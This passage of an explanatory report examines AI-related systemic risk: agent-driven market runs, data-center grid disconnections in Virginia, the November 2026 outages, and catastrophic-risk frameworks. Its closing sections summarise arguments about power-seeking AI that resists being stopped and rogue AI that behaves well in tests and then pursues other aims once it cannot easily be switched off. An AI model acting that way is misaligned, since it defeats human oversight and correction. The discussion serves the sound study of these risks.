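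A trading halt for AI agents alone would be harder to arrange, since an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. Halting all trading avoids that problem but also keeps out people who might have bought. Bank deposits have no easy equivalent, because a bank that freezes withdrawals gives every customer a reason to fear it has run out of money.

### Borrowing to build AI

Investors could also lose heavily on AI even if no agent traded shares or moved deposits. Companies are borrowing to build data centers, and they may be unable to repay if AI earns less than they expect. Breeden says that AI companies had funded most of this construction from income and share sales, but that borrowing was rising rapidly. According to EconoTimes, Barr compared this borrowing with that for telephone and internet networks around 2000, and Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank,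 warned that funds might have to sell other investments if their AI holdings lost value. The Financial Stability Board adds that investors' own borrowing, high share prices and optimism about AI could make a fall in prices worse. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) predicts that losses would spread more through loans to data centers and reduced orders to suppliers than through household debt. These risks also need different remedies, because varying agents' selling rules would not help a lender whose borrower cannot repay.

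## Do data centers make power grids less stable?

Data centers can disturb the power grid when many of them disconnect at once. Since 2024, large groups of data centers in Northern Virginia have disconnected within seconds three times, though the grid kept working each time. The largest disconnection, in July 2026, removed about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, roughly what three large nuclear reactors produce.

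### Why losing a customer is a shock

Power lines store almost no electricity, so at every moment power stations have to produce as much as people are using. In most power stations, steam, gas or water turns a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on a connected grid turn in step. In North America they produce current that alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If demand exceeds supply, the rotors give up some of their energy to cover the difference and slow down. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up.

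Suppose a grid supplies 100 gigawatts (GW), exactly what its users want. If a 1 GW power station fails, the grid is 1 GW short, and if factories that use 1 GW shut down instead, it has 1 GW too much. Operators can correct a surplus by turning power stations down, without cutting anyone off. But the resulting high frequency or voltage can damage equipment, and generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn the surplus into a shortage.

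Operators are also less prepared for a surplus. They have long kept reserves in case a large power station fails, but most demand used to come from many small users who rarely stopped at the same moment. NERC's *Incident Review* notes that planners had not prepared for large simultaneous losses of demand. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the American grid and much of the Canadian one.)

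### Three dips in a minute

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches cut off the line within a twentieth of a second. The switches then reconnect the line, because many short circuits are brief, for example when a branch brushes against a line. This one was permanent, and the switches at each end made three attempts to reconnect, which led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one briefly lowered the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

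When the voltage drops, most data center backup systems switch the servers to a battery, and they switch back once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. Others use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to reconnect those sites to the grid by hand.

Many sites also had a control that counted the dips. If it detected three, typically within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone manually reconnected it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand immediately disconnected from the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connections, none of which lost more than 85 MW. The grid could easily have handled losing any one of them.

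The switches and the counters both worked as designed, but together they caused the problem, as with the two programs that drove up the price of a textbook. If the switches had waited a little over a minute between attempts, the dips would have come in pairs and no counter would have reached three within a minute. NERC now advises utilities to consider data centers when they set the switches' timing.

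Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7 percent above normal. Neither rise was dangerous, although operators had to lower the voltage. Another disconnection of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025.

### July 22, 2026

The next disconnection was two and a half times as large. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its metal sleeve. Badly tightened bolts had apparently made the sleeve overheat, according to preliminary findings by the local utility, Dominion Energy, which accompany Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). The switches again cut off the line correctly and tried to reconnect it. Within 24 seconds, data centers using 2,970 MW had moved to backup power, and data centers using another 1,099 MW soon did the same.

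PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., blames the first wave on equipment that is too sensitive to voltage changes. According to Dominion's timeline, the fault and the attempts to reconnect the line caused four voltage dips within 21 seconds, which would also have been enough to trigger counters like those of 2024.

PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the loss of so much demand. This is plausible but not certain. In Dominion's timeline, the second wave came 67 seconds after the first, shortly after two more attempts to reconnect the line, so further voltage dips may have contributed. PJM's data, however, indicate that nearly all the demand had gone by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave.

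PJM's operators reduced the output of power stations and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes. The rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that people in Northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and strange noises from their refrigerators and air conditioners.

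Reports of the event give different figures for its size, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 3,000 MW | Demand that went offline, in PJM's operating data from the same day |
| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across PJM's whole area, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's area, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 4,069 MW | The two waves added together |

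PJM first rounded the total to 3,800 MW and later put it at nearly 3,900 MW. The two waves add up to more than either measured fall in demand, perhaps because some sites returned to the grid before others left it. The first wave was close to 3,000 MW, which may be why Savalia (2026) still used the 3 GW figure in August in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*.

### How fast the frequency rises

Engineers can estimate how quickly a sudden imbalance starts to change the frequency:

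df/dt = Δ*P* · *f* / (2*HS*)

Here Δ*P* is the imbalance, *f* the normal frequency and *S* the total capacity of the running generators. *H* measures inertia as the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply the generators' full output. The 2 is there because this energy depends on the square of the rotors' speed, so raising the speed by 1 percent takes about 2 percent more energy.

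PJM is part of a much larger grid that covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains. If that grid has 600 GW of generators running and *H* is 4 seconds, the rotors store 2,400 gigawatt-seconds of energy. A surplus of 3.8 GW adds 3.8 gigawatt-seconds every second, or 0.16 percent. The rotors speed up by half that percentage, so the frequency rises by about 0.05 Hz per second. On a grid with only 60 GW running, it would rise by about 0.48 Hz per second.

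The formula describes only the first moments, before generators respond. In July 2026 the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Generators in the eastern grid generally have to stay connected up to about 60.5 Hz, so the rise used less than a fifth of the margin above the normal 60 Hz. On the 60 GW grid, the frequency would reach 60.5 Hz in about a second if nothing responded. Texas has its own grid, which is often not much larger than 60 GW, so frequency is a bigger concern there than in Virginia.

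Connections to neighboring grids helped PJM, just as lending among many banks helps absorb a small loss. PJM's exports jumped from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW within 30 seconds, so its neighbors initially took most of the surplus.

### Why voltage may matter more

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. The 3,869 MW that disconnected was well under 1 percent of the 600 GW in the example, but 22 percent of demand in Dominion's area. Generators in Florida could help steady the frequency, but they could do almost nothing about the voltage in Virginia.

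Voltage tends to fall along heavily loaded lines, so utilities install capacitor banks to raise it. When a large share of demand disappears, the lines lower the voltage less, but the capacitors keep raising it. In July 2026, automatic controls and operators disconnected capacitor banks, and operators also used other equipment to lower the voltage.

If high voltage makes more customers disconnect, the voltage rises further. If PJM's explanation of the second wave is right, it was a small cascading failure of this kind. A much larger one blacked out Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. High voltage caused generators to disconnect, including some that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Data centers did not cause that blackout, but it is good evidence that rising voltage can bring down a whole country's grid.

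### Power swings from AI training

AI training can also disturb a grid without any site disconnecting. When a company trains a large model, tens of thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. They use much more power while calculating than while waiting. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that this could change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

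Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each use 1 kilowatt while calculating and 0.4 kilowatts while waiting. If they all work in step, the site's demand repeatedly swings by 60 megawatts. If each chip instead waited half the time, independently of the others, total demand would typically vary by only about 0.1 megawatts. Ordinary data centers are closer to the second case because they serve many users who do unrelated things.

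A swing of 60 MW is tiny compared with the eastern grid, but its timing can make it dangerous. Groups of generators far apart can oscillate against each other, with each cycle often taking a few seconds. If a site's demand rises and falls at the same pace, the oscillations can grow. In January 2019, a faulty control at a Florida power plant made its output swing by about 200 MW every four seconds, and power flows in New England swung by about 50 MW.

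Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned in a 2025 paper, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, that training could damage grid equipment in this way. Batteries can smooth the swings, and so can chips that limit how quickly their own power use changes. Operators can also run pointless calculations on waiting chips, but this wastes electricity. Training swings have caused no known blackout, and there is much less evidence of actual problems from them than from disconnections.

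### Which rules are binding

NERC began working on the problem in August 2024, when it set up a task force a month after the first large disconnection, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. This was the third in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

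NERC's alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies, such as recording how data centers respond to faults and setting up direct communication with them. It also tells planners to find out how quickly each site's demand can change and whether the site trains AI. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the companies had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but did not have to take the seven actions. The alert placed no duties on data centers.

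On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), binds NERC rather than data centers. According to PJM, the first standards will not include minimum requirements for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a disturbance. PJM expects NERC to add those in 2027.

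*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November. PJM (2026) wants to require ride-through from sites that use 50 MW or more. Texas's ride-through rules for data centers took effect in August 2026.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NERC's alert of May 4 | Grid companies had to reply, but the seven actions are voluntary |
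| FERC's order of July 16 | Binding on NERC, which has until December 31 to file standards |
| NERC's November proposal | Awaiting FERC's decision |
| PJM's proposal of November 16 | Awaiting FERC's decision. PJM wants it to take effect on January 16, 2027, and would give existing sites at least a year to comply |
| Texas ride-through rules | In force since August 2026 |

PJM says its proposed rules would have reduced the effects of the July disconnection if data centers had been following them. Experience with wind and solar power gives some reason for optimism. Wind and solar equipment also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 PJM and the companies that use its grid approved voluntary guidelines to stop this. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that Texas shows firm rules need not slow construction.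 But he runs a company that develops power infrastructure, and the first sites built to the Texas standard have not opened yet.

The 50 MW threshold could exempt some sites that add to the risk. The connections that lost demand in 2024 lost an average of only about 25 MW each. Some belonged to larger sites, so it is unclear how many sites would be exempt, but many small sites with the same settings can disrupt the grid as much as a few large ones. NERC considered a 20 MW threshold in the spring before raising it to 50 MW in a later draft.

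### How much AI had to do with it

Protective equipment, not AI, disconnected these sites. It followed simple, fixed rules, unlike the agents in the imagined smart grid. The 2024 disconnection was a correlated failure, because many sites close together had similar settings and experienced the same dips. The 2026 disconnection probably was too. Such failures can therefore happen without capable AI, and replacing one AI model with another would not prevent them.

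AI affects grid stability mainly by adding demand. Much of the work in Northern Virginia's data centers is ordinary computing, and neither PJM nor Dominion has published AI's share of the demand that disconnected. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030. If the same fraction disconnected at once as in July 2026, the grid would lose around 15 GW of demand, enough to raise the frequency of the 600 GW grid by about 0.2 Hz per second. This estimate is pessimistic, because a voltage dip affects only nearby sites and new sites may have to follow stricter rules.

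The grid kept working in all three cases, so none was a systemic failure. They are still a serious warning, because planning studies had not predicted such losses and the largest came two years after NERC began investigating the first. In September, PJM (2026) reported that its head of system operations had called this type of operation "unsustainable".

Data centers could also make the grid more stable. PJM (2026) is working with the company Emerald AI and several data centers on ways to postpone some computing when electricity is scarce. But if software at dozens of sites resumes that work at the same moment, the sudden demand could destabilize the grid, as with the home batteries that all start charging at once. Limits on how quickly a site may change its demand would help. PJM plans to develop such limits but did not include them in its November proposal.

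## Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

In November 2026, email, air travel, banking and a classified government network all failed within six days. There is no evidence that an AI agent or an AI-assisted attack caused any of these failures. Some bankers and officials think AI contributed indirectly, by finding so many software flaws that organizations broke their own systems while hurrying to fix them. This explanation is plausible for the banks and possibly for the government network, but it fits the two largest failures, email and air travel, poorly.

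### Six days of failures

Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, describes the four main failures.

| What failed | When (Eastern time) | Known effects | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, mainly its email service | From 11:20 a.m. on November 12, for almost 24 hours | Most users could not open their mailboxes | A hidden defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
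| US flight departures | November 13, from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. | About 12,462 canceled flights, not all directly due to the halt | Router trouble that flooded a network with data |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | Delays at several major banks | A software bug |
| The National Security Agency's classified network | November 17. Officials gave no duration | Staff could not use it to exchange classified information | Routine maintenance |

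Microsoft has not said how many people lost their email. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the number at 450 million, but that is close to the total number of users of Microsoft's office software, and some of them could still connect.

According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), this was the longest nationwide halt to departures since September 11, 2001. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had found its network unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that guide planes between airports. This was a systemic failure, though a short one, because airports across the country lost one of their main functions for almost five hours.

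Two smaller failures added to the alarm. Some apps used by United Airlines pilots stopped working for half an hour on November 16. On November 17, Apple Pay and iCloud stopped working for many people after a faulty internal update.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack (ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026)).

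### How Microsoft's email service failed

Microsoft has explained its failure in the most detail. Connections to Exchange Online, its email service, pass through gateway servers. In July 2026 the company began installing a fix with a hidden defect on these servers. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the company's preliminary review at length, the defect involved locks. A lock lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, while the others wait. A server with more processor cores can run more processes at once, so more may end up waiting for the same lock. Microsoft had run its load tests only on older, weaker servers, where the problem was less likely to appear. It installed the fix around the world over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months.

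Three ordinary conditions then coincided, as Microsoft (2026) describes in its final review of November 20. Planned maintenance had taken nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity out of service, so the remaining servers each had to carry about 16 percent more. On the evening of November 11, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway. The next day, North American traffic reached its usual peak. Microsoft says the gateway could have handled all three conditions together without the defect. (Its preliminary review had blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue rather than on planned maintenance.)

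Under this load, some servers froze. Microsoft's traffic system moved their users to servers that still worked, but those servers had the same defect and now carried more traffic, so they froze too. The outage was therefore both a cascading failure and a correlated one. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage, but a separate fault kept them from working.

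CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports on outside measurements by Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox. Within 14 minutes of the first sharp drop in traffic, half of the 32 worst-hit locations had lost more than half their normal traffic. People's phones and computers kept trying to reconnect, which raised connection attempts by up to 68 percent. If the last fifth of the servers still working had shared those attempts equally, each would have received about eight times its usual number.

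These attempts also kept the failure going. Whenever engineers restarted a server, the waiting devices overwhelmed it again. Researchers call this a metastable failure, which sustains itself even after the original trigger is gone.

Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old (Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026)). The company has a second gateway, but Exchange Online was too large to move there, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026). Engineers started to restore the older code fifteen hours after the trouble began, then brought the servers back in batches, beginning in Asia and the Pacific. Users had their email back by late morning on November 13, but Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until that night (365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*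 (2026)).

### Too many repairs at once

One hypothesis is that AI contributed to the outages indirectly, by prompting rapid software repairs. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months. Attackers can use similar models, so an organization that learns of a flaw has good reason to fix it immediately. But each repair changes a working program and may break other programs that depend on how it worked before.

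Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites these figures from The Wall Street Journal.

More repairs will cause more accidents even if nobody hurries. Suppose each repair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important. With 170 repairs, the chance of at least one accident is about 16 percent, and with 1,400 it is about 75 percent. If hurried testing doubles the risk of each repair, the chance with 1,400 repairs rises to 94 percent. The true figures will differ, partly because no organization uses every program that Microsoft repairs.

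The strongest claim that rushed repairs of flaws found by AI caused the outages rests on anonymous sources. Three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed these repairs. An unnamed congressional official said organizations were pushing through more repairs at once "than the system was designed for". The account of what the executives and the NSA said is secondhand, though Tangermann (2026) treats it as an admission in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*.

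Some people have made similar claims publicly. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, blamed recent problems at banks on urgent AI-related security repairs (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is well placed to know what banks are doing, but he also has an interest in this explanation, since urgent security work sounds better than carelessness. Clayton said companies were repairing flaws on a much larger scale than before. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also blamed the rush to repair flaws, but added that investigators still had to determine what caused the incidents.

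Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, suggested that AI could be contributing more directly, through systems able to write and change code. Walker notes that AI helps engineers produce code faster than others can review it, so mistakes may get through. This is plausible in general, but nobody has traced any of the November failures to code written by AI. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, denied that "AI tooling" had caused the company's outage.

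### The case for coincidence

Large computer services failed in similar ways long before AI could find software flaws. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that such cascades have happened for decades and that the November failures have very little in common with one another.

Other failures in 2026 had ordinary causes too. In February, the internet company Cloudflare ran a program to remove unused network addresses. The program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses before engineers stopped it (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). In October, a damaged underground cable cut off power to a Google data center in London.

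At first sight, the outage-tracking data support both sides. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to November 16, the most in a year. But according to Walker, it recorded only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

Microsoft's outage caused most of the record number of reports. In *'The whole internet screams at once'*, Gioino (2026) attributes almost 3.9 million American reports to it, out of a total of 6.4 million for the seven days to November 17. That total was four times a typical week's. Without Microsoft's outage, it would have been about 2.5 million, or 1.6 times a typical week's. The number of reports mostly reflects how many people use a service and notice that it has failed, so it is a poor measure of how many separate failures occurred.

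The cluster is also less surprising than it looks. Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 reports from the United States in a day. The failure of Apple's services brought the week's total to four. If a typical month has five such outages and they happen at random, about 3 percent of weeks will have four or more, or one or two weeks a year. In the past year, two other weeks had more than four. Mark Giles, the research director at Downdetector's parent company, called the timing "a bit of a coincidence" and said that, apart from the pandemic years, outages have become less common since about 2022.

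The timing also doesn't fit the simplest version of the indirect explanation. Microsoft released its record update in October, but there were few outages that month. This is only weak evidence, because organizations may install repairs weeks after they come out, and the defect at Microsoft took months to do any damage.

Downdetector cannot identify causes, and its data would not include a failure on a classified network. The data show that the week was not very unusual, but the failures could still have been related.

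### How well each explanation fits

The defect at Microsoft came from a repair that was apparently not rushed. The company installed it in stages over several weeks, and it ran for months before it failed. Microsoft described it as a fix for an earlier issue, which could have been a security flaw or an ordinary bug. Even if AI had found that issue, the failure would suggest incomplete testing more than a rush to repair in November.

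The evidence against an AI role is strongest for the halt to flights. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper wire with fiber to modernize the network, not to make a security repair, and had finished more than 70 percent of the work. The FAA's first findings pointed to two sites that had flooded the network with data, including one in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router.

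On November 30, L3Harris said that two types of router had proved incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fiber had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). In December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a router error and poor network monitoring had contributed (Airways, *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*). These accounts leave little or no role for AI. However, an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry said that investigators had not yet reached a final conclusion (EconoTimes, 2026, *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop*).

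The indirect explanation is most plausible for the banks. Chase blamed a software bug, which could have come from a security repair or any other change. Moynihan's statement and the anonymous accounts both point to repairs, but Moynihan runs a different bank, and neither source gives a technical explanation of what went wrong at Chase. The bug also delayed transactions with other banks, so their customers may have had trouble even if their own bank made no mistake.

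The NSA's network is the hardest case to judge. The agency cited routine maintenance, but the anonymous sources said it had told Congress that rushed repairs were to blame. Both explanations could be true, since maintenance often includes security repairs, but routine work is not usually rushed. The network is classified, so outsiders may never learn the cause.

### Organizations that investigate themselves

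Almost everything the public knows about these failures comes from the organizations responsible for them. The United States has a body for reviewing major incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it has had no members since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed them partway through an investigation of Chinese hacking. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) points out that the White House also had no national cyber director when he wrote in late November. He thinks the organizations' explanations may be accurate but are also self-serving, and wants an independent body to check them.

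A full board might not have settled the question. It could not force anyone to provide evidence, and none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had also complained that nothing prevented its members from having conflicts of interest.

Members of Congress have proposed replacements. A bipartisan bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the root causes of incidents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers also want safeguards for AI agents that the federal government uses. A separate Senate bill would give a new board the power to demand evidence. Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

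An investigator could test the indirect explanation with facts the organizations probably already have, such as which change set off each failure, whether that change repaired a security flaw, whether AI had found the flaw, and how much testing they skipped. It would also help to know how many rushed repairs caused no trouble. If banks installed thousands of them that month and one went wrong, the rush may still have been worthwhile.

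### Strain without a faulty AI

AI can put a system under stress even when every model works as intended. When a model finds a real flaw, people still have to write, test and install the fix. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection has improved dramatically but correction has not kept up.

Suppose a bank can properly test 200 repairs a month, but 700 arrive. It can either put off 500 of them every month, which leaves attackers more and more known flaws to use, or spend less than a third of the usual time testing each one and risk breaking its own systems.

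This is a form of overload, like the surge of agents' work that GitHub struggled to handle. GitHub's surge came from users who had chosen to use agents, but a bank that uses no AI can still have to deal with many repairs, because other people's models can find flaws in the software it runs. The strain could also affect many organizations at once, since they use the same programs and receive the same repairs on the same day.

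The strain may ease, because old programs contain a limited number of flaws and AI can also help to write and test fixes. But new programs will bring new flaws, and a test can find only problems that occur under the conditions it reproduces.

Installing repairs in stages means that a fault that appears immediately affects only a few machines. This safeguard missed Microsoft's defect because it caused no trouble until the servers were unusually busy. Working barriers between regions, or a quick way to undo an old change, would have limited the damage even though nobody found the defect in time.

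The November outages are therefore weak evidence of how much harm AI-found flaws have done so far, but better evidence of how much harm a single bad repair can do, whatever prompted the repair. If AI keeps the number of repairs at eight times its former level, even careful organizations will probably install more faulty repairs like Microsoft's unless their testing improves.

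## How systemic risk compares with frameworks for catastrophic risk

The outages of November 2026 kept people from reading email, boarding planes and moving money, but the longest known one lasted about a day. Researchers who study global catastrophe worry about much larger events, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Many also worry about AI and have their own frameworks for analyzing it. Some researchers start with a possible source of harm, such as a terrorist or a power-seeking AI. Others start with the systems that keep people alive and ask how those systems could fail.

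### What counts as a catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of enormous loss of life and well-being around the world. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest the death of a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, as a rough guide to the scale. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, so it would have had to be more than fifty times as deadly to reach that scale. Saeri and colleagues used a far lower threshold in their expert survey, of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

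Arnscheidt and colleagues describe worldwide societal collapse, one kind of global catastrophe, as a rapid change to a state in which most people can no longer meet their material needs. This is a systemic failure on the largest scale, because it is defined by the loss of a function rather than by the number of deaths.

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, as extinction would, but it need not kill anyone. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if everyone had enough to eat. A war that killed a tenth of humanity might not qualify if the survivors rebuilt.

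These definitions require value judgments about which futures are about as bad as extinction, which is partly why Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk". The word "potential" is also hard to define, as Joseph Carlsmith explained in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If it means the best future that is still open, a dictatorship does not count as a catastrophe, because the dictator could always choose to step down and let a wonderful future begin. If it means the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability, then bad news alone can count as a catastrophe. For example, if astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than people had thought, the average would fall although nothing had happened to anyone. Carlsmith leaves this problem unsolved and loosely defines a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of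 the futures civilization could realistically reach.

Systemic risk has no minimum death toll, so the short halt to American flights in November counted as a systemic failure. An existential catastrophe can happen without a breakdown, since power grids and banks could work well under a permanent dictatorship.

### An AI that seeks power

Carlsmith's argument begins with the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system can usually achieve its goals better with more money, computers and influence. If people build systems more capable than themselves and get the goals wrong, those systems may try to gain power at people's expense.

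The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65 percent |
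| They have strong incentives to do so | 80 percent |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40 percent |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65 percent |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40 percent |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

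Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He calls the numbers unstable, and using optimistic to pessimistic values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent. Companies now sell agents that carry out long plans, so the first two premises look more likely than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged would give about 10 percent.

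A long chain of premises can make the final probability too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the estimate. Three premises at 90 percent each give 73 percent, and six give 53 percent. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but this is a weak check because he already knew his first answer.

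Causing $1 trillion in damage is far short of taking nearly all power from humans. By the figures Carlsmith cites, $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. People would probably respond to a $1 trillion disaster by recalling products and passing laws. Carlsmith thinks this might be enough, but he says it might not work if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from each failure, or if careful developers lose business to reckless ones.

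His most important contrast with ordinary accidents is that a power-seeking AI would resist efforts to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. Spare power lines and backup servers protect well against ordinary accidents, but they may be much less effective against an opponent that looks for a way around them.

Carlsmith deliberately limited his argument to harms that involve power-seeking, so his 5 percent figure is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. It excludes, for example, the harm from trading agents that all sell at once or farmers who all plant the crop that their software recommends.

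### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cover more ground and sort the dangers by their source.

Malicious use is the intentional source of catastrophic risk. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. The system generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons within six hours.

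An AI race is a structural source of risk because the pressure comes from competition, not from anyone's wish to do harm. Armies may automate their weapons because their rivals have, and companies may release models before they finish testing them.

Organizational risks are risks of accidents. While cleaning up some code, researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model. Overnight, the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text instead of the helpful and uplifting text they wanted.

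The last source of risk is rogue AI, where the danger comes from the AI system itself. A system might pursue a badly chosen goal to an extreme, or its goals might drift over time. It might also behave well in tests so that people deploy it, then pursue other aims once they can no longer easily switch it off.

The sources of risk can combine. For example, a company racing its competitors might spend less on security, which could let someone steal its model and sell it to terrorists. Other researchers divide the subject differently, for instance into decisive and accumulative risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the groupings in this literature "fairly subjective".

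Much of systemic risk would come under two of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories, organizational risks and the AI race. Drawing on Perrow's theory of normal accidents, they conclude that organizations cannot prevent every accident and should concentrate on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes. But most of their organizational remedies, such as audits and a strong safety culture, apply to one organization at a time and could miss failures that arise between firms.

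They also recommend keeping AI out of places where shutting it down would be extremely costly, such as critical infrastructure. This would help against both rogue AI and dependence without a fallback, though power companies and banks are already introducing it there. Their proposals also include an off-switch that major countries could use to deactivate AI systems worldwide. But if hospitals and payment systems could no longer work without AI, using the switch would itself cause a systemic failure, and governments might hesitate until it was too late. Manual fallbacks would therefore make the off-switch more credible, though people usually justify them by the risk of ordinary outages.

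### Starting from the systems people need

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each possible catastrophe by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems include physical conditions (such as sunlight), the human body, ecosystems, food supply, health care and utilities.

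Their example is an asteroid that people lack the technology to deflect. The impact raises dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the world's harvests. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could ruin them in the same way. Governments that study each danger separately may therefore undervalue a remedy that works against all three. Suppose a program to grow food without much sunlight costs $10 million a year and is worth $4 million a year as protection against each danger. The program costs more than it is worth against any single danger, but it is worth $12 million a year against all three.

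A failure in one region is not a global catastrophe unless something spreads it. Avin and colleagues say it could spread through winds and ocean currents, reproducing organisms, transport and communication networks, self-copying software, and ideas that people pass on. They note that a cyberattack could move between critical systems at the speed of digital communication and shut down hospitals, mines and power plants.

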